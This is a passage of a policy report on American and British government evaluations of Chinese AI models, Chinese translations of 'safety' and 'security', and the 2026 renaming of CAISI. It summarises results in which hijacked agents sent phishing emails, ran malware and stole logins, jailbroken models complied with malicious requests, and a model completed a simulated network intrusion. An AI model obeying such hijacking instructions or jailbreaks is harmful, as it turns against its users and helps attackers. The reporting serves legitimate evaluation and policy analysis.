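For the first assessment, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

In the security tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

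CAISI also listed cost among DeepSeek's weaknesses, but it based this on a single comparison. GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). iHLS, a security news site, pointed out that CAISI matched the models by performance and not by size. That is sensible, since customers pay for results, but it doesn't show that American models in general were cheaper. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers couldn't have used GPT-5 mini. Its nearest American option was the open-weight gpt-oss, and the headline figures don't show how gpt-oss did by itself.

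The political test consisted of 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, iHLS reported. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported rates of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for American models. An English-speaking user would therefore have encountered such narratives about twice as often with V3.1 as with an American model, but still infrequently.

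Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion than the tests supported. He said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had found specific faults in three models from one company. Some of those faults were serious, but a developer can fix a vulnerability to hijacking in its next model, and American models also fail these tests, though less often.

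There is little published criticism of the method. Winsome Marketing, an American marketing firm, objected that CAISI had built some of the benchmarks with other federal agencies, and had not specified which narratives it tested or how it decided what was accurate. The first point is fair, because outsiders can't check private tests made by a government with a stake in the result, although keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training their models on them. The second point seems overstated, since CAISI later referred readers to a section of the full report for the method of its censorship test.

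A better objection is that CAISI published no matching test of whether models repeat American government narratives. A newspaper in Brazil choosing between a Chinese and an American model would want to know about both.

### The political test after 2025

CAISI used an expanded version of the political test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot AI model, that November. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points, about the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7 per cent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These results are more useful to a buyer than the "four times" of September because they show that the problem depends mostly on the language of the question. CAISI warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

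Some of the capability results were also less favourable to American models than the summary suggested. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, slightly above GPT-5 and 11 points above Opus 4, but it lagged behind both in most of the hacking and software tests. CAISI also found that people had downloaded it only a tenth as often in the month after its release as they had DeepSeek R1 over the same period after its own.

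None of the three assessments from 2026 includes a political test, although the Action Plan had told CAISI to look for Communist Party positions in Chinese models. CAISI did not explain the omission in any of them. The center still has that task, since its current description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems.

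### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It explained its calculation clearly enough for a reader to follow.

CAISI began with the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, recording for each task whether a model solved it. It then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

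p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

It converted the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

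The last step turns points into months. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, two of them were not public, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

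The "eight months" figure is an average of very different results. On three mathematics contests V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, within three points of GPT-5.5. On hacking challenges it scored 32 per cent against GPT-5.5's 71, though CAISI estimated the 32 from only part of the test. On abstract puzzles the scores were 46 and 79. These puzzles were the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, so they counted for more than any single mathematics contest, and a different weighting would have produced a different number of months.

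The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in ability. If American companies make a large advance in the spring, a Chinese model can stay eight months behind while the difference in ability grows. The number does not measure danger, because it mixes skill at hacking with skill at school mathematics.

The cost result was the reverse of the one in 2025. CAISI compared V4 only with GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token (a short piece of text). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison leaves out money spent on failed attempts. CAISI stated that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient, which is some evidence that its testers were not just seeking results unfavourable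 to China.

### Mixed results for GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a fuller report, and on one point it contradicts the conclusions Lutnick drew from DeepSeek. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none of the best ones succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to invent new attacks, which GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

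In CAISI's misuse tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten practical tasks that involved writing working attacks on a known software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked just as dangerous.

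GLM-5.2 was similar in capability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. That gap was two months shorter than DeepSeek V4's, but the two are not directly comparable because CAISI had since dropped the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, from its benchmarks.

The test settings also affect the comparison. CAISI switched off the American models' outer layer of safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to test what the models could do. It switched them back on for the safety tests, to see what the public could get from the models. Each choice is reasonable, but together they show American models at their most capable and best protected, a combination ordinary customers can't buy. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, and acknowledged that Z.ai's online service might have given different results.

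That setup is fair for a company that downloads the model. CAISI also made the more important point that such a company can remove the safeguards, however well they work.

### British tests of the same models

Kyle had told the British institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which makes no distinction between allies and adversaries. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* followed this approach, comparing open models with closed ones. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but did not mention that both are Chinese.

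The institute was concerned about how long defenders have to prepare for new kinds of cyberattack. When a closed model becomes able to carry out such an attack, its developer can monitor users and ban some of them, but nobody can do this once an open model has the same ability. The institute estimated the time between the two at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This reasoning would apply equally to an American open-weight model.

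The two governments largely agreed on the measurement. Both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier, though the British institute found it closer to Opus 4.5 in longer simulated attacks.

The British and CAISI evaluations differed far more on price. The British evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability, and found that a solved task cost $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Opus, about 45 times as much. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini and found that the two cost roughly the same, with V4 slightly cheaper. Neither result is wrong, and they differ because the evaluations used different American models for comparison.

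In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published the results four days before the date by which the company planned to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did nothing to stop it, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could break into a small, poorly defended network by itself.

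The institutes called these results preliminary, and a discrepancy in the scores supports their caution. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks, but CAISI had scored it at 21.4 per cent a few days earlier. The 2.6-point difference is more than twice the standard error CAISI reported, and neither report explains it.

### Responses in China

Neither the Chinese government nor any of the three developers is known to have responded directly to the American findings. CAISI noted in July that Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, but the company's August announcement of its next model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), included a result on ExploitBench.

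Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a planned two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release. The announcement came four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, but Z.ai's language echoed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which is a likelier influence than anything CAISI wrote.

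In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. It suggests that officials in Beijing worry about some of the same abilities as the Americans do, though it was not a reply to them.

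Several organizations have tested GLM-5.3. NIST lists it among the subjects of the American center's publications. According to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026), Japan's institute, which kept "safety" in its name, found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranked it first among open-weight models at hacking. A body can therefore test a Chinese model's hacking ability without having a mandate about adversaries or "security" in its name.

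### Safety, security or competitive intelligence

The best defence of the American assessments is that people use these models and need to know their faults. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and CAISI's first report. A firm that lets an AI agent read its email should know how easily a stranger can take control of the agent, and the developers had often published nothing about this. A supporter quoted by Axios said the findings confirmed old warnings that Chinese models are "easier to subvert".

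The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a broader version of this argument in November. The chairmen behind its report compared Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Replacing it later cost billions. The argument concerns dependence on a rival country, so it would hold even if the models had no technical faults. The committee also found that low cost and near-frontier performance were driving the models' adoption. That finding fits CAISI's 2026 results much better than Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "trailing far behind".

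The tests of hijacking, jailbreaking and help with cyberattacks are security work, and they are the most valuable part of the reports. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 comes closest to the early warning that governments intended the institutes to provide.

The measurements of cost, downloads and months behind the frontier are mainly competitive intelligence. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment also included Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no bearing on whether the model is safe. A capability gap can matter for security, and the British treated it as time to prepare, but CAISI's overall figure ranks countries and gives defenders little to act on. The political test is harder to classify because it matters to readers and voters but measures neither accidents nor attacks. Publishing it beside the hijacking results made those results look more partisan than they were.

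CAISI's assessments became more neutral in tone over time. Those from 2026 refer to "PRC models" rather than adversaries, include no boastful statements from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and credit Chinese developers where the results support it.

None of CAISI's published findings on Chinese models concerns loss of control, and none of the 2026 assessments describes a search for backdoors, although Lutnick had asked for one. The House committee warned that Chinese models can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect", and a backdoor is the obvious example.

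## How the new names read in Chinese and in talks with China

Kyle's one-word change is hard to show in Chinese because the usual word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), is also the usual word for "security". In a literal translation, "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" can both become 人工智能安全研究所, so a Chinese reader may see the same name before and after Britain's change.

The Center for AI Policy pointed out the double meaning on the day of Kyle's announcement, and called English one of the few languages that separate safety from security. Chinese does have narrower words for protection against attackers, but Chinese writers on AI don't use them much.

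The American renaming of June 2025 is as obvious in Chinese as it is in English, because a literal translation of "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" does not contain *anquan*. The British renaming, after which the institute kept most of its work, is nearly invisible in Chinese.

### Chinese versions of the names

*英国人工智能发展现状与治理模式* (上海外国语大学, 2026) is a guide to Britain's AI industry that three researchers at Shanghai International Studies University wrote for Chinese companies expanding abroad. It translates both British names and adds the English in brackets. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper whose English title is "Not All anquan Is the Same", leaves both names in English, even in the Chinese text.

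| English name | Chinese | Pinyin | Word for word | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI 安全研究所 | AI ānquán yánjiūsuǒ | AI *anquan* research institute | 上海外国语大学 |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI 安全研究院 | AI ānquán yánjiūyuàn | AI *anquan* research academy | 上海外国语大学 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 人工智能安保研究所 | réngōng zhìnéng ānbǎo yánjiūsuǒ | AI protection research institute | Built from the terms that Zhao proposes |
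| US AI Safety Institute | 人工智能安全研究所 | réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ | AI *anquan* research institute | Literal translation |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 人工智能标准与创新中心 | réngōng zhìnéng biāozhǔn yǔ chuàngxīn zhōngxīn | AI standards and innovation center | Literal translation |

The Shanghai researchers kept *anquan* but changed the word for "institute" from *yanjiusuo* to *yanjiuyuan*. Both translate as "institute", but a *yuan* is usually larger or more senior than a *suo*. A Chinese reader who skipped the brackets would probably conclude that Britain had promoted its institute. The researchers may have thought so too, since they write elsewhere of its "institutional upgrade" (制度化升级), but there they seem to mean a plan to give it a legal basis.

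The guide also doesn't keep to its own distinction between the names. It mostly uses the old Chinese name for the institute's work after February 2025, and one passage on investment uses the old English name as well. The two Chinese names seem to refer to separate bodies in a passage on planned legislation, which describes a law that would make companies' testing agreements with the *suo* binding and also set up an independent *yuan* as a regulator. Companies have a further reason to be wary of that passage, since the institute still depends on voluntary access.

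Other names in the guide lose the same distinction. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which Britain announced in November 2024, appears as AI 安全实验室, or "AI *anquan* laboratory". Britain then had a safety institute and a security laboratory, and the English names suggested a division of labour, but the Chinese names use *anquan* for both.

Even so, the researchers understood what Kyle had announced, and wrote that the institute's responsibilities had grown from evaluating models to managing AI risks across a wider range of national security. Their readers need this explanation because the Chinese name doesn't show the change. A long guide can include it, but there is no room for it in a headline or a list of delegates.

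### A proposal for two Chinese words

Zhao, a cybersecurity researcher at Wuhan University, opens the May 2026 paper with Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Zhao takes the change of a single word as proof that "safety" and "security" mean different things in English, and proposes that Chinese computer scientists and engineers keep *anquan* for "safety" and translate "security" as *anbao* (安保), or as *anbaoxing* (安保性) when they mean a property of a system.

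*Anbao* is an existing word for protective security. Zhao gives the example of a committee where the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there discuss how to protect staff and projects. Zhao found other candidates too narrow. *Anfang* (安防) makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, and the word for confidentiality leaves out attacks that alter data or shut down a service.

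Zhao distinguishes safety from security using a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Each can affect the other. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and an emergency password added for safety can let an attacker in.

Zhao's best argument for using separate words for safety and security is a hypothetical review of a self-driving car. The manufacturer presents an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptable, and claims to have dealt with every dangerous situation it identified. But an attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and install one that alters how the car perceives the road. The manufacturer's safety claim then fails because of a security problem. Zhao argues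 that if the review documents use *anquan* for both kinds of problem, the reviewers may check only whether the list of dangerous situations is complete, and not how the car verifies its updates.

This is plausible, but Zhao gives no real case in which Chinese reviewers missed an attack because of the word. Zhao acknowledges that experienced engineers can tell the two meanings apart from context, and is concerned instead with forms, databases, course titles and checklists, where nobody is there to explain which meaning the writer intended.

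The problem is worst in phrases that need both "safety" and "security". "Security-informed safety" is an approach in which engineers consider possible attacks when they judge whether a system is safe. Translating both words as *anquan* turns the phrase into something like "*anquan* informed by *anquan*".

In a milder example, the Shanghai guide translates "systemic AI safety", the British institute's work on AI's effects across society, as 系统安全. Zhao recommends that term for "system safety", a branch of engineering, and warns that readers can also take it to mean "system security".

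Zhao answers three objections:

- *Anquan* is already fixed in laws, standards and the names of academic subjects. Zhao considers this the strongest objection and would leave all official names alone. Authors would write the official term first and add the new one in a note.
- *Anbao* sounds like a word for guards and police. Zhao replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" also came from outside computing, and that the association with public protection is useful.
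- Safety and security overlap too much to separate. Zhao compares them to causes and symptoms in medicine, which doctors distinguish precisely because one affects the other.

The first objection is stronger than Zhao allows. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both have *anquan* in their names, so an author who followed Zhao's advice would need two terms for the same field for years. Other authors will also find *anbao* hard to use consistently, since even its main advocate doesn't manage it for a page. Shortly after announcing that the paper will use *anbao* for security from then on, Zhao describes a standard for vehicle cybersecurity with *anbao* in one half of a sentence and *anquan* in the other.

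The British institute is also a more awkward example than Zhao suggests. By the rule of thumb, misuse of a chatbot is a safety problem, because the harm runs from the system to its surroundings, but Zhao's glossary lists misuse under AI security. Loss of control fits *anbao* even less well, since there may be no attacker. A Chinese reader who saw 人工智能安保研究所 would reasonably assume that the institute had stopped working on loss of control, but it has expanded that work, so the vague word describes the institute better than *anbao* would.

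Zhao's rules avoid this result, perhaps by accident, because authors who follow them leave the official names of institutions unchanged. The rules would still matter for everything Chinese researchers write about the institute's work.

### What *anquan* covers in Chinese AI policy

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security." For example, a national committee for cybersecurity standards issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架). Chinese uses *anquan* for both the committee's field and the document's subject, but the first is usually translated as "cybersecurity" and the second as "safety."

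According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), the 2025 edition of the framework warns that future AI systems may "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks the framework goes further here than the American and European documents in the same comparison. So a committee that ordinarily works on cybersecurity published one of the starkest official warnings about loss of control. English speakers ask whether a body with "security" in its name will still study loss of control, but Chinese readers have much less reason to ask, because *anquan* already includes it.

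Having separate Chinese words for safety and security wouldn't settle which of them covers loss of control, either. Singhal defines safety as keeping the risk from a whole system, including the people who use it, at a level that society tolerates, and security as enforcing rules that the system's owner has written. A model that escapes its developer's controls has broken the developer's rules, so Singhal classes the controls against this as security measures, even though companies call them safety. By the rule of thumb in Zhao's paper, the harm such a model does would count as a safety problem. Singhal and Zhao both cite the British renaming as an example of the difference between safety and security, but they define that difference differently.

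The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's official counterpart to the institutes, dates from early 2025, around the time Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey by the American think tank IAPS, found several government-linked organisations in China doing similar work to the British and American institutes. CnAISDA is a network of several Chinese institutions, most of which appear in that survey. In August 2025, IAPS called it China's "official AISI counterpart". Neither Britain nor the United States still had an AI Safety Institute by then, but the old name had become the general term for this kind of body.

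The word "development" in CnAISDA's name probably reflects a formula that Chinese leaders have used for years, telling officials to 统筹发展和安全 (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), or coordinate development and *anquan*. They apply it to the economy, energy and food as well as technology, and official translators usually write "development and security". CnAISDA's English name uses "safety and development" instead. "Safety" made sense for a body meant to deal with foreign institutes that still had the word in their names when CnAISDA was planned.

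The pairing also resembles what ministers in London and Washington were saying. Kyle's press release promised both security and growth, and Lutnick put "innovation" in the American name. But Lutnick dropped "safety" in favor of innovation, whereas the Chinese name keeps *anquan* and presents the two aims as compatible.

### Talks before and after the renamings

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement means the same in English and Chinese because it specifies a decision and who has to make it, so the two sides didn't have to choose between "safety" and "security" to write it.

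Scientists have also met outside government, where they have the advantage of not having to follow official vocabulary. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers, still had "safety" in their name when they met in Shanghai in July 2025, after the British and American institutes had dropped the word. The participants' statement was about keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions and under human control.

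Britain was also in contact with China both before and after the renaming. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing in October 2024 (pictured in Singer 2024). In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in *The House* magazine, Taylor (2026) writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with both the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents. "In touch" could mean regular meetings or just good information, but either would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the word "security" had cut Britain off from China.

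### Does "security" help or hinder?

One theory is that the word "security" makes talks with China harder because it suggests rivalry between states. Another is that it makes them easier because it is closer to how Chinese officials speak. The evidence on both is indirect, since it comes from translations and official tasks, not from negotiators' accounts of the talks.

The first theory doesn't fit the American case, because the center's name doesn't include the word "security". In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, listed obstacles to cooperation between CnAISDA and the United States, including uncertainty about the American center's future and the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety. Both raise doubts about whether the Americans had a stable institution and wanted to discuss safety at all. The new name may have added to these doubts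 by omitting "safety", but a different name would not have removed them.

The center's tasks are more likely to cause friction in talks than the difference between "safety" and "security". Besides assessing "adversary" AI, the center is still supposed to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST. The experts behind CnAISDA want to build common international standards to reduce catastrophic risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Both sides can therefore say they favour "standards", a word that sounds neutral and translates easily, and still want opposite things.

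In Britain's case, the theory is more plausible if it is about people rather than vocabulary. A Chinese professor may hesitate to share research with a body that works with the Home Office and the defence laboratory, whatever its name is in Chinese. The researchers at Shanghai International Studies University (上海外国语大学) show no such unease. They describe the institute as a global benchmark (标杆) for evaluating AI and list its reputation among Britain's main advantages over competitors. But they were advising companies on where to invest, and people who advise on diplomacy or intelligence may be more wary.

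The second theory has a simpler flaw. Both "safety" and "security" translate as *anquan*, so the British gained no common ground by changing the name. At most, the new name makes it easier for British officials to discuss cyberattacks and accidents in the same meeting, which their Chinese counterparts would expect to do anyway.

Translation from Chinese into English can cause more trouble. The Shanghai guide ends with the hope of a global system of AI governance that is 安全可靠 (*anquan kekao*). An English translator has to choose between "safe and reliable" and "secure and reliable", though the Chinese author may have meant both. Many British readers would take "safe" as an offer to work on accidents and unreliable models. "Secure" could also mean protecting models from theft, which is difficult to discuss with a country you suspect of wanting to steal them.

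This vagueness can help two governments agree on a text, because each can read its own priorities into *anquan*. It becomes a problem when they have to decide what to do. An agreement to "cooperate on AI *anquan*" could lead one side to send specialists in loss of control and the other to send police officers who investigate online fraud. Negotiators can avoid this by naming the harm, as Biden and Xi did with nuclear weapons. For example, they could agree to warn each other if an AI agent escapes its operator's control, without deciding whether that is a matter of safety or security.

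## The US center is renamed again in 2026

The government renamed the American center in autumn 2026 because President Trump disliked the words "artificial intelligence", giving it its third name in three years. Kyle and Lutnick had each introduced a new name along with new instructions in 2025, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either name. In 2026 the government left the center's instructions almost unchanged, so this case is the closest to a controlled test of the effect of a name.

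### The executive order of 29 September

Trump tried out the new term at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media site, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep the old term. "Super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

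On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The copy he posted online also carried the signatures of six technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The center has tested models from both companies.

Under the order, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) quotes a further instruction that agencies "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is hard to see how an agency would follow this instruction when it answers a letter from an AI company.

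The order leaves the wording of statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged and doesn't require agencies to revise documents they have already issued, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Wiley also warned that federal language may diverge from the international standards, state laws and company policies that refer to AI. This is awkward for a center that is supposed to help the United States dominate international standards, since the committees that write them will keep using “AI”.

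The order uses the US Code's definition of AI to define super intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so it includes a bank's fraud filter. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the word ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders presumably used it in that sense when he called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

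American officials now use one term for both everyday software and the hypothetical machine at the centre of many fears about loss of control. Readers have to work out from context which one an agency means, a problem similar to the one *anquan* causes in Chinese.

The overlap may be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition, which made the proposal due on 28 November. Kratsios had to send it to the president, not publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he met the deadline. He also had to consider changes to existing laws that mention AI, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

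This part of the order is the most likely to affect the center. Wiley expects the proposals to cover the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards. If Congress defined super intelligence as only the most capable models, "SI systems" in the center's task list could come to mean only those models, which would narrow the center's remit even if the list itself didn't change.

### How agencies complied

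Giella found that agencies have mostly complied, but some of their pages use both "super intelligence" and "AI". The State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme on the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

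NIST was among the quickest agencies to retitle its pages. Its topic page *Super intelligence*, first published in 2017, had its new title by the day after the order, although it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". NASA took longer to retitle a 2024 explainer, now called *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen 2024), and in November was still "working to update its communications". A NIST notice used almost the same words, so the two agencies were probably copying a template.

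Even the White House website still had a page headed "Lead the World in AI" three days after the order. The heading now reads "Lead the World in SI". Trump set no date for the switch, as Inside the Suits points out, so a page that still uses "AI" doesn't break any rule. Such pages are better evidence of how fast an agency updates its website than of whether it objects to the order.

The open resistance came from outside the executive branch. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government did. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

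### From CAISI to CAISSI

The center's name had to change because it contained "AI" and appeared on a government website. The exact date of the change is unclear, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October.

The government chose the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which adds only one letter to the old initials. Simply swapping the terms would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation. The "AI" in CAISSI now stands for "Advancing Innovation". Keeping those letters probably also explains why innovation comes before standards in the new name, an order that might otherwise look like a change of priorities.

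The center's task list is almost the same as the one Lutnick announced in June 2025. It gives a very different impression from the name, which on its own could easily suggest that the center's job is to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

| Task | Commerce Department, June 2025 | NIST, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Security of AI systems; help for industry, with the Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of NIST | Security of SI systems; help for industry, with "NIST staff" |
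| Agreements and evaluations | AI developers; three examples of demonstrable risks | SI developers; the same three examples |
| Capabilities and competition | American and adversary AI | American and adversary SI |
| Weaknesses and foreign influence | Adversaries' AI | Adversaries' SI |
| Work with other agencies | Five named partners | The same five |
| American interests abroad | Dominance of AI standards, with the Information Technology Laboratory | Dominance of SI standards, with "NIST staff" |

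NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" eight times in the center's list of six tasks. Because the order defines both terms the same way, the replacements don't change what the center is supposed to do. The revision was also fairly mechanical, since the list still says "Department of Defense" even though Trump has ordered that department renamed the Department of War.

The only other substantive difference is that the Information Technology Laboratory is no longer named in two of the tasks. The laboratory manages NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and its scientists are also "NIST staff", so the edit may mean nothing. It could also mean that the center no longer has to go through the laboratory when it works on standards. NIST may have made the change before the autumn, in which case it is unrelated to the new name.

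The Commerce Department ended its 2025 announcement with a promise that the center would "continue to operate within NIST". The center's current page doesn't include that promise. The omission proves little, since such a reassurance fits a press release better than a web page, but the promise was in some doubt by the time the center had its new name.

### Directors, money and the White House

The center lost two directors in 2026 while it was still called CAISI. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and advised the deputy commerce secretary. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to Bennet's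 *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the center still didn't have one.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. This has to cover staff and tests of increasingly expensive models, as well as two tasks about foreign AI that Kyle never gave the British institute.

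In October, the administration planned to change who supervises the center by moving three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters attributed this to the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. That official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would have been around the time of the trouble over its directors.

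The later Associated Press report differs slightly. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity, said officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That may be a first stage of the October plan or a looser version of it. Neither account is official, but both describe the center moving toward reporting to the White House.

Surprisingly, Kratsios was in line to oversee the government's main group of testers fifteen months after he had objected to safety testing at NIST. He was also drafting the legal definition of what they test.

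### Access to models before release

The center's role in federal policy grew in June 2026, almost four months before it was renamed. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models before giving it to other trusted partners.

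Some officials had compared the planned system to the FDA, which approves medicines before companies can sell them. Trump's order rules out that kind of approval by forbidding any mandatory licence, clearance or permit, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft from May would have allowed access for up to 90 days, and the final order allows up to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reported that some people in the industry had wanted 14.

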